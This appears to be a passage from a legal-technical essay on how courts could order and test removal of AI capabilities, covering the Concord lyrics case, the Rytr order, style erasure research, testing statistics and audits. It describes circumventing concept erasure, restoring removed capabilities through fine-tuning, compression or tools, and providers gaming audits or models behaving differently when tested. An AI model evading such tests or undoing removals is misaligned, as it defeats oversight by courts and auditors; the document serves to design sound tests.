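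The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on lyrics they owned or controlled, but Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025. She called the scope of the request "elusive and poorly defined", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The request went far beyond the 500 listed songs to hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers might acquire later, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. The publishers could not say how many songs the injunction would cover and, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement*, did not offer Anthropic a definite way to identify them.

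The judge denied the preliminary injunction partly for vagueness and partly because the publishers had not shown harm that money can't repair, which such an injunction requires. She found that the damage to their reputation came mostly from Claude's outputs, which the stipulation had dealt with, and that they had not shown that training on lyrics reduced their licence fees.

Farella Braun + Martel conclude that the obstacle to such injunctions is a lack of legal clarity, not technical feasibility. This is true of the request before the judge, but the publishers had already given up the technically difficult part by telling her they were not asking Anthropic to retrain existing models or withdraw them from sale. If they had asked for that, she would have had to consider whether anyone could check the result.

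The publishers could probably have fixed the vagueness with a list, as in the Napster case. An order about training could refer to a database of lyrics and give Anthropic a set period to act on additions. A list also makes proof much easier. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs now in the case. They set the outputs beside the originals, and a linguist confirmed the overlap.

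The judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 over whether the training was fair use but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). No decision seems to have followed. In early November a judge also dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

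Her trouble with categories matters for any final injunction. The publishers object both to lyrics that Claude recites and to "new" lyrics that it writes, which they say compete with human songwriters. Their lawyer told the court that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. A list of songs can define only the recited lyrics, so an order against the new ones would have much the same problem as an order against a style.

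### Rytr and the definition of a service

A regulator can avoid lists by defining a type of service. The FTC alleged that Rytr's AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. A settlement the FTC approved on 16 December 2024 barred Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or promoted as generating customer reviews or testimonials.

The Rytr order was easy to test because it restricted what the company offered and how it advertised, not what its model could do. An investigator could check much of the company's compliance by reading its website. A general writing tool that produced glowing product reviews on request would apparently have complied.

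The FTC's order against Rytr lasted about a year. Under new leadership, the agency decided in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had never described a violation of the law. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December 2025. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The FTC also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, under which it had to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr agreed to the reversal. Nobody had complained that the order was vague, so even a precisely defined order can be set aside if it forbids something lawful.

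Some capabilities can be defined precisely without naming a service. Minnesota's definition of nudification does this reasonably well. For the ability to find software flaws, an order could specify a type of flaw and a set of programs in which an expert has secretly planted flaws of that type, and cap the share of them that the model may find. This test would measure something definite, but its relevance to real attacks would depend on the programs chosen.

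### Why a style is harder than a song

A style has no agreed boundary. A court can print a song's lyrics in an appendix, but it can only print examples of a style, and people will disagree about what the examples have in common. For an illustrator, they might point to her line, her palette, or her habit of drawing children from behind. She shares some of these with her teachers and with younger artists who admire her. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim, such as removing a general concept, into a task for an algorithm.

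Users can also get around a filter on her name by asking for "loose ink outlines, flat ochre washes and long evening shadows", or for the look of one of her books.

Copyright protects an artist's drawing of a fox in a raincoat but generally not her way of drawing foxes, so it won't settle where her style begins and ends. The US Copyright Office considered artists' complaints about AI imitation in its 2024 report on digital replicas and did not recommend a new right in style. Style can still matter in a dispute over a particular work. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York judge found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's magazine cover of a New Yorker's view of the world, and he counted the similar style as part of the evidence. But the poster had also copied details of individual buildings. An order against a style alone would therefore probably need the company's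 consent. Without it, an appeals court might object that the order corrects no violation, as the FTC did with Rytr.

### Erasing a style from an image model

Researchers have tried to erase styles since 2023, and their experiments show which parts of an order a company could meet. Most of the experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. At each step the model predicts which part of the image is noise, and the user's prompt influences the prediction.

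Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed only the name of the style. They compared the original model's prediction when it received the artist's name with its prediction when it received an empty prompt. The difference is the push that the name gives the picture. They then trained a copy of the model so that the name pushed the other way:

new prediction (name) = old prediction (empty) − η × [old prediction (name) − old prediction (empty)]

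η sets the strength of the erasure. Thirteen people judged the results for five modern artists, and the method balanced erasing the chosen style with preserving other artists' styles better than competing methods did. In the same year, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to respond to a request for a Van Gogh painting as it would to a request for any painting (*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

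Both methods change what a name does. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether the model could still draw what the name used to produce. They left the altered weights unchanged and used a few example pictures to search for an artificial "word", a short list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt. They recovered erased concepts, including artists' styles, from models altered by every method they tried. One artificial word can hold very little information, so most of the skill must have come from the weights rather than the example pictures. Only a control model could show how much of it came from training on the artist.

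*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning versions of Stable Diffusion on unrelated images brought back some of the concepts that had been erased from them. An order about a style therefore has to specify which version of the model it covers and what happens when the company updates the model.

*UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that Zhang, Fan and colleagues published in 2024, measures how completely a method erases its target and how much it damages the model's other output. It has 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and a classifier decides which style each generated picture shows. After erasure by Gandikota and colleagues' method, about 99% of the pictures requested in the target style no longer showed it, but the model drew the other styles correctly only 81% of the time. Kumari and colleagues' method removed the target style from only 61% of pictures,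 but the model still drew the other styles correctly 96% of the time. In 2025 Cywiński and Deja reported 96% and 99% on the same two measures for *SAeUron*, a method that finds the internal signals that correspond to a style and blocks them while the model is drawing.

*SAeUron* leaves the original weights unchanged, so the last result shows suppression rather than removal. The benchmark is also easier than an illustrator's case would be. Its styles are sharply defined because software applied each one to the same photographs. The researchers had also taught the model these styles by fine-tuning shortly before erasing them, which probably made them easier to remove, as it did with facts in language models.

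Other evaluations from 2025 were less favorable. Amara, Humayun and colleagues, in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found that erasing one concept often damaged others that looked similar or had related names. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguished between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that make it less able to produce the concept. Some models that resisted prompts still drew the erased concept when the researchers gave them part of a picture to complete. A company could therefore pass a test that used only prompts even if its model would still draw the concept from an uploaded image.

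### How to measure a style

A style is easier to measure than to define. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists. A general-purpose image classifier then matched 81% of the imitations to the right artist, compared with about 1.4% expected from guessing. So at least some styles are distinct enough for a classifier to recognise in an imitation.

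The classifier had to match every picture to one of the artists, though. A picture can be closer to the illustrator's work than to that of the 69 others and still not look much like hers. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, instead trained a model to score how similar two pictures are in style, using about half a million images labelled with artists and movements. This avoids the forced choice, but someone still has to decide what score counts as too similar.

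In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of three popular image models with the work of 372 artists. They found that simple prompts put only about 20% of the artists at risk of having their style copied. For the rest, a company could have passed a test of style removal without changing its model, so a court also needs the original model's score.

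### A draft order for the illustrator

Suppose the company has agreed in a settlement to remove the illustrator's style, and the judge wants an order that an expert can test. It could contain these terms:

1. **Reference works.** An appendix reproduces 60 of her drawings and 60 by each of four illustrators who work in a similar manner. For this order, her style is whatever lets trained judges tell her drawings from theirs.
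2. **A check on the judges.** Before the test, the judges sort 100 real drawings they haven't seen. They must attribute at least 80 to the right illustrator. If they can't, her style isn't distinct enough to test in this way.
3. **Prompts.** An independent expert writes three sets. The first uses her name, misspellings of it and the titles of her books. The second describes her manner without any of these. The third names the four similar illustrators. All three include subjects that she has never drawn, so that judges don't mistake a fox for a style.
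4. **Models.** The original model, the altered model and a control model never trained on her work all receive the same prompts.
5. **Judging.** The judges see the pictures in random order, without the prompts or the name of the model, and attribute each one to one of the five illustrators or to none. A trained classifier may sort a larger batch, if the company has never had access to it and it agrees with the judges on a sample.
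6. **Threshold.** On each of the first two sets, the share of the altered model's pictures that judges attribute to her may exceed the control's by at most five percentage points.
7. **Collateral damage.** On the third set, the share that judges attribute to the right illustrator may fall by at most five points from the original model's.

Because the company agreed to removal, the expert would also repeat the first two sets after a restoration attempt within a stated budget. The number of pictures would depend on how much error the court can accept. With invented results, the first round might look like this:

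| Prompts | Original model | Altered model | Control model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her name: attributed to her | 71% | 9% | 7% |
| Description only: attributed to her | 38% | 31% | 12% |
| Similar illustrators' names: attributed correctly | 64% | 49% | 63% |

The company passes the test on her name, where the altered model scores two points above the control. It fails on descriptions, where the gap is 19 points, and it has made the model 15 points worse at the other illustrators' styles. A company that had erased the name and little else might well get results like these. The control was never trained on her work but still scores 12% on descriptions, because some of them lead to pictures like hers anyway. She can't fairly ask the company to do better than that.

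The four similar illustrators should be people who have agreed to take part or who died long ago. Otherwise the order would require the company to keep imitating four people who may object as much as she does.

Rule 65(d) affects whether the expert can keep the prompts secret from the company. In *Carl Zeiss Meditec, Inc. v. Topcon Medical Systems, Inc.* (Linn, 2022), an appeals court struck down part of an order that did not identify the trade secrets it covered, but noted that courts in California and neighbouring states may attach a confidential appendix. Hiding part of an order from the company that must obey it is much harder to justify than hiding an appendix from the public. It would be safer to put the reference works, the rules for writing prompts and the threshold in the order, and to treat the prompts as evidence that the expert gathers later. The company would then know exactly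 what the order requires without knowing the prompts.

### Where the draft would still fail

A suitable control model may not exist, and another company's model might score low only because it draws badly. The expert could instead use an illustrator who first published after the altered model's training ended, much as a test of lyrics could use newly released songs. The expert would describe the newcomer's style to the altered model and count how often judges recognised it in the model's drawings. This gives a rough idea of how often a description alone produces a recognisable style, but the original illustrator's style might be easier or harder to describe than the newcomer's.

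The expert also can't write every description. Users who want her style will share the phrases that work, and they have more time than the expert. The order could let her submit new phrases each year for the same test, but that would keep the case open.

Her style will probably change after the appendix is written. If her next book is in charcoal, a model that imitates it perfectly may still comply with an order based on 60 watercolours. Updating the appendix whenever she publishes would bring back the problem in *Concord*, where the judge objected to a set of works that kept growing.

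The draft may also forbid too much. If a younger artist has independently developed a similar style and uses the model to colour her own sketches, the judges may attribute the results to the illustrator. The expert could leave such uses out of the test, but a company trying to pass will probably weaken the model for them anyway. The limit on collateral damage covers only the four styles chosen for it.

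The order covers only what the company does. If the company has published the weights, a stranger can fine-tune them on the author's books and post a small add-on file that restores her style for anyone who downloads it. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents, and people in "active concert or participation" with them who have notice of the order. A hobbyist who has never dealt with the company probably falls into none of these groups.

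## How much testing supports a finding that the capability is gone?

An order can define a failure precisely without specifying how many tests the company has to pass. Suppose an expert sends an image model 3,000 requests for pictures in an illustrator's style, and the judges attribute none of the results to the illustrator. The model could still fail on one request in every 1,000. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 1,000 forbidden pictures.

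### The rule of three

The figure of one in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. If a model fails a fraction p of the time and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

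This rule is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without complications could still have a complication rate of 1%.

The 95% in the rule means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the company has a 95% chance of being in compliance.

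Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionately more tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but that ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur checked has 2,100 prompts.

The tests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. An expert might reach 3,000 requests by thinking of 120 ideas and wording each in 25 ways. If a model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others, so they add less information than new ideas would. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 wordings and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent tests,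 and the upper limit rises to roughly one in 300.

A single failure counts against the company if the order forbids the output altogether, but it can help the company if the court has to decide whether the model fails 1% of the time or only 0.5%. In 520 tests, the court would expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. Exactly one failure is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, so that result is evidence for the lower rate.

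### When users look for weak points

The rule of three applies only to requests drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the model produce the illustrator's style every time. An expert who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has a 74% chance of missing it. If a user later finds that phrasing and posts it on a forum, the failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a forbidden answer, including prompts that hadn't yet produced one, and found that much of the risk came from the few worst prompts. They used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to estimate the highest probability in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came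 within a factor of ten of the true figure.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a court, but accepting it is better than assuming that a clean result on a small test means zero risk. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tests and that users don't learn from their failed attempts, but determined users do.

Researchers usually test language models after unlearning by making them choose the most probable next word every time, which gives the same answer on every run. Commercial chatbots generally choose with some randomness, so users can get a different answer by asking again. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly questioned a small Llama model that had unlearned facts about fictional authors, and scored the most revealing answer to each question.

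| Model | Best of 1 answer | Best of 128 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearned with a common method (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with the researchers' own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The evidence that the NPO model still remembered some of these facts is the gap between its score and the retrained model's, which grew from 0.037 to 0.123. The NPO model's own score rose much more, from 0.206 to 0.745, but the retrained model, which never learned the facts, still scored 0.622, presumably because it made enough guesses to get many of them right. A claimant who showed the judge only the NPO model's scores would greatly exaggerate how much it remembered.

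The last row raises the opposite suspicion. The researchers repeatedly searched for leaks and trained the model to avoid them, and it now produces the facts far less often than the retrained model does, which looks more like suppression than removal.

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts if it distinguishes models with the capability from models without it. Suppose a team of experts gets a positive result from 90% of models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely for a model without the capability as for one with it. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

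But if the team also gets a positive result from 85% of models without the capability, perhaps because its retraining teaches them the capability, finding nothing is very weak evidence that the capability is gone. The expert has to run the same attack on the original model and on a control that lacks the capability, and report both success rates. If she tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, she has to count them as one trial, because the prompts depend on one another.

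### Can a test show whether a model learned from a record?

Orders about training data need a different kind of test, such as membership inference, in which the tester tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular record. The tester usually checks how well the model predicts the record, because models tend to predict text unusually well if they have trained on it.

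A membership inference test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular work, is weak evidence that a company used that work. The claimant has to show how often the test would wrongly indicate training on the work when there was none. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, point out that measuring this directly would require retraining the model without the work, which a claimant can't do with a large commercial model. Testing the model on newer material doesn't solve the problem, because that material also differs in other ways, such as the dates and events it mentions.

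Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also frequently flag unseen records that resemble ones in the training data. A company's lawyer could demonstrate this to a jury. In the illustrator's case, a test might flag one of her drawings only because the company had trained on a fan's copy of it.

A claimant who prepares in advance can do better. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then later check how well the model predicts that number compared with every other number the publisher might have picked. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the real number ranks among the best k of N possibilities is at most k/N. For the best 1,000 of a billion, that is at most one in a million. The test requires no retraining. After unlearning, a middling rank would show that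 this test can no longer detect the number, but not that the model has lost what it learned from the article.

### A test that rejected a correctly retrained model

Researchers often treat a model as having forgotten a record if membership inference can no longer distinguish that record from ones the model never saw. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tests whether that reasoning is valid.

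They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records at a time, either abstracts of scientific papers or passages from books. They chose 200 of the records to forget, then exactly retrained the models by repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting point on only the other 800. A sound test should find no trace of the 200 records in a model retrained this way.

Their membership score was the chance that the test would rank a randomly chosen forgotten record above a randomly chosen comparison record. A score of 0.5 means that the test can't tell the two groups apart, and a score far from 0.5 in either direction means that it can. They accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The retrained models scored as follows:

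| Records | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Book passages | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On the book passages, the test rejected models that had undergone the correct procedure, probably because the comparison group was unsuitable. The researchers wanted to know only whether the later fine-tuning had included a passage. But the collection labels books by whether the starting model had probably seen them in its original training, and the two groups of books also differ in other ways. When the researchers replaced the comparison passages with unused ones from the same pool as the forgotten passages, the Qwen score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

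They tried this repair only after seeing the failure, and on only one of the four combinations, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Still, a court relying on the original test would have found against a company that had done everything right. Testing the starting models beforehand would not have exposed the problem, because those models scored about 0.46 on both collections.

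A good membership score isn't enough either, since a company can also get one by ruining the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore required the same version of a model to meet three conditions:

- Removal: the membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Selectivity: the model gets worse at predicting the forgotten records by at least half as much as exact retraining makes it, while its predictions of the other records change by no more than a fifth of that amount.
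- Usefulness: perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on the records it should keep and on new text.

This joint test was run on the Llama model and the paper abstracts, where the membership score had proved valid. Exact retraining passed in all three runs. Three approximate unlearning methods, including a version of gradient ascent that alternates with ordinary training on the records to keep, failed at every setting tried.

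Gradient ascent was either too weak or too destructive. At four of seven strengths its average membership score looked fine, but perplexity on the records the model should have kept was at least 12 times as high as before, and at one strength about 49 million times as high. Averaging over runs was also misleading, because a company releases one model and that model has to pass. At one setting the average over three runs met the limits for selectivity and usefulness, but only one of the runs met both, and none met the limit for removal.

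An ordinary update on 200 new records, with nothing deleted, also worsened the model's predictions of the forgotten abstracts. The effect was 13% as large as that of real deletion. A slight worsening in these predictions therefore isn't evidence that anyone deleted anything.

The results cover small models and data added by light fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't claim that the three methods always fail. The limits of 0.45 and 0.55 are practical tolerances, and a stronger membership test might find traces that this one missed. But the same order of testing would suit any court that can get a suitable control model. The court would run the test on the control first, and wouldn't use it on the company's model if the control failed.

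### Rare targets and false alarms

A test can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of items that are real targets, t the share of targets that the test catches, and f the share of other items that it flags by mistake, then:

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a monitor uses a classifier to search 100,000 of a company's pictures for the illustrator's style, and 100 of them have it. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 pictures correctly and 4,995 by mistake, so under 2% of the pictures it flags have the style. If a second classifier had the same error rates, and the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, still only about 27% of the pictures flagged by both would have the style.

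Gulati and Wunder examined the same problem in tests that compare a model before and after exact retraining to identify the deleted records. The two best tests ranked deleted records above retained ones more than 99% of the time. Gulati and Wunder project that, with one deleted record for every 100 others, only 36.5% to 79.3% of the flagged records would actually be deleted ones.

A claimant who reported all 5,090 flagged pictures as breaches would overstate the number of breaches more than fiftyfold. People need to examine the flagged pictures before anyone counts them as breaches. They should also check a sample of the unflagged pictures, because the classifier missed five real imitations.

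### Who chooses the tests, and who sees them

A company that chooses its own tests can choose ones it will pass. A claimant wants the model to fail, so they will look for unusual requests that bring out the capability. That helps find a breach but gives a poor estimate of how often breaches happen. An independent expert could draw one set of requests at random to measure the failure rate, let both sides propose others, and report the results of the two sets separately.

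Repeated attempts also make a model more likely to pass by chance. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 requests without a failure. If the company can retake the test with new requests and an unchanged model, it has about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three tests. The expert should therefore report every attempt. Xu and colleagues also want each score reported with the number of samples and an estimate of its uncertainty.

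Some of the requests have to stay secret until the test is over. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made its advertising look cleaner than it was. xAI's rerun of Offlimits' prompts in the Amsterdam case had a similar weakness. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any.

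A company may need to cheat very little to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues show that in a fairness audit with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, a company could hide a difference between the groups that is one percentage point over the limit by changing two answers. An auditor who already knew the true answers to 20 of the questions, because she had asked them through ordinary accounts, would still have less than a 10% chance of catching either change.

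Their solution makes the company answer a much larger set of questions, without being able to change its answers later. The auditor then uses encryption to retrieve only the answers she needs without revealing to the company which ones they are. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set. If it had to falsify 10% of them, the auditor would catch it 88% of the time by checking the same 20 known answers.

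This would work less well for a removal order, because the company could refuse every question that seemed to concern the forbidden capability without knowing which ones counted. The expert would learn more by comparing the audit account's results with those of ordinary paid accounts, in case the company has made its model behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. More generally, both a developer and a model may perform differently when they can detect a test.

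### Who has to prove what

The amount of testing a court needs also depends on which side has to prove its case and on the standard of proof. Someone who asks an American court to hold a company in civil contempt generally has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is stricter than the usual civil one, under which a claim only has to be more likely than not, but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

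The company can also argue that the order didn't clearly forbid what it did. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), creditors had tried to collect legal fees from a man after a bankruptcy court discharged his debts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a court may hold a creditor in contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred its conduct (SCOTUSblog, *Taggart v. Lorenzen*). The test is generally objective. A company can't avoid contempt by sincerely but unreasonably believing that the order allowed its conduct, although its good faith may affect the penalty (Mann 2019, *Justices reject subjective standard on sanctions for violating the bankruptcy discharge*).

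The law firm McCarter & English's *Creditors may be held in contempt for violating a bankruptcy discharge order* points out that the court took this test from cases outside bankruptcy. The test should therefore apply to an AI company too. It would help a company that installed a filter after a judge told it to "remove" a capability without defining the word. It would help much less if the order stated a failure rate and a testing method.

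Some courts also accept substantial compliance as a defence. In a 1993 case about video recorders, *In re Dual-Deck*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "a few technical violations" don't amount to contempt if the party has made every reasonable effort to comply. A company whose filter fails very rarely could use this defence even if the order forbids every failure, but it would need to show its efforts to comply as well as the failure rate.

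If the company wants to end the order, it has the burden of proof. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change a consent decree must show a significant change in circumstances. The company would therefore need evidence that the capability is gone, and couldn't rely on the claimant's failure to find it.

### Four failures in 5,000 tests

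Suppose a court order bans an AI photo editor from undressing people and defines a breach as more than one failure per 1,000 requests of an agreed kind. A year later, an independent expert runs 5,000 such requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and gets four forbidden pictures. The claimants ask the court to hold the company in contempt, while the company asks it to lift the ban.

An editor exactly at the limit would fail about five times in 5,000 tests. If each side has to produce a result that would occur less than 5% of the time at the limit, the possible outcomes are:

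| Failures in 5,000 tests | What the result supports |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | The failure rate is below the limit |
| 2 to 9 | Neither side has shown its case |
| 10 or more | The failure rate is above the limit |

Four failures is slightly better than the limit requires, so the court should deny the contempt motion. But the company hasn't shown that it complies. An editor exactly at the limit would have four or fewer failures 44% of the time, and one that failed at 1.8 times the permitted rate would do so about 5% of the time. The court should therefore keep the ban, which is consistent with denying the motion.

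(The 5% level is a statistician's convention, and clear and convincing evidence has no agreed number. A judge would also consider other evidence, such as a monitor's report.)

If the order forbade every such picture, each of the four failures would violate it. The company might still avoid contempt by showing substantial compliance, but it could hardly claim that the capability was gone. If the order required removal from the weights, even 5,000 tests of the product without a failure wouldn't justify lifting the order, because a filter could produce the same result.

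The judge could order more tests. The number needed depends on how far the editor's true failure rate is below the limit. If the true rate is one in 5,000, about 6,300 tests would give the company a better than 80% chance of proving that it complies. If the true rate is four in 5,000, just under the limit, the company would need around 140,000 tests for the same chance, and improving the editor may be cheaper.

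## How can anyone show that the removal has lasted?

Suppose the company improves its photo editor and passes the next round of tests. The result covers only the version the expert tested. The company will go on to update the model, compress it and connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can bring the capability back by accident.

### How a removed capability comes back

Researchers have studied routine updates most closely. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. With Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method, a face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of the pictures before the update and 95% afterwards. The figure rose from 0% to 69% with EraseDiff, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE. Erased objects sometimes reappeared in response to a different request.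 For example, one model drew a car, which had supposedly been erased, when asked for an aeroplane.

Customers often fine-tune models too. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. With UCE, which had held up well on celebrities, the share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 28% to 54%. (The detector also counted bare feet and bellies as nudity.) A court therefore shouldn't assume that a method will keep one capability out because it kept out another.

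Van Gogh's style returned less readily. With Gandikota and colleagues' method, it appeared for 2% of ordinary prompts before training on the dog photographs and 8% afterwards. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts, so the increase may be only three pictures. The rise was clearer for prompts designed to attack the model, from 26% to 58%. Li and colleagues' own method does not change the parts of the model that later fine-tuning tends to preserve. With that method, after the same training, nudity appeared for 6% of test prompts and Van Gogh's style for 4% of ordinary ones.

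If customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers and a removed capability returns, the company can apply the unlearning again. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), a language model regained nearly all of its performance on hazardous biology within 200 steps of fine-tuning. The researchers had saved the change that unlearning made to the weights. When they added it again, the biology scores fell, even in models that had been fine-tuned on the forbidden material.

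Later removals can also undo an earlier one. *ICU-Bench* (2026) put models that handle text and images through 100 successive removal requests and kept retesting them on the material from the first request. With some methods, part of that material came back.

A successor model trained from scratch can learn the capability again from fans' copies of the illustrator's drawings, or from the old model's imitations that users have since posted. Many of these images won't carry her name, so a search of the new training data could easily miss them.

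Compression can restore a removed capability without any training. Companies often compress a model to save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small set of values (16 with four bits). Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.62 to 0.58. Both round to 0.6, so compression erases the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a language model that had 13% of its original knowledge of some books after unlearning and about 89% after compression.

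Whether compression revives a removed capability depends on how severe the compression is. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven removal methods that work by adding a small set of weights to the model. Eight-bit compression revived nothing, but four-bit compression revived much of what the effective methods had suppressed. Results differed when the added weights were merged into the model, so an expert should test the exact version of the model that the company serves.

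A retrained model is a useful control. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised a retrained model's memorisation scores by at most 2.8 points. A large jump in an unlearned model's scores after compression is therefore good evidence that its weights still held the material. Newer methods help lower scores after compression. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced one compressed model's score on forgotten news articles from 49.8 to 36.9.

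A product can use tools such as web search to retrieve information that was removed from its model. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on copyrighted books. Its score fell from 37.9 to 9.7 after unlearning, then rose to 29.8 when it could use tools. On facts about public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored 68.6, higher than the original model without them (57.7). Further training to avoid looking up or revealing the answers lowered that score to 47.5, but such training suppresses the capability without removing it.

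An image product with a search tool could similarly fetch the illustrator's drawings and work from them. This would breach an order that the product must not imitate her, but not an order about the weights.

### Published weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, find out who has them or repair them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform can survive. Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't use that platform, so its controls don't apply.

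The evidence that a removal will last must therefore exist before publication. An auditor would need to run restoration tests with a budget matching that of the most determined people likely to download the model, and to test the compressed versions that hobbyists use. Models trained on filtered data, like the biology models that resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, are currently the most promising candidates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that erasure methods, including theirs, generally can't guarantee that a model will resist direct retraining on the erased concept.

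One advantage of published weights is that the file never changes, so the company can't accidentally undo the removal. But recovering the capability may get easier as people find better methods. If an auditor repeated the restoration test every year and one year recovered the capability, the company could only stop distributing the file and remove the capability more thoroughly from its next model. A court that wants lasting removal should require the company to pass the test before it publishes the weights.

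### Which model is the public using?

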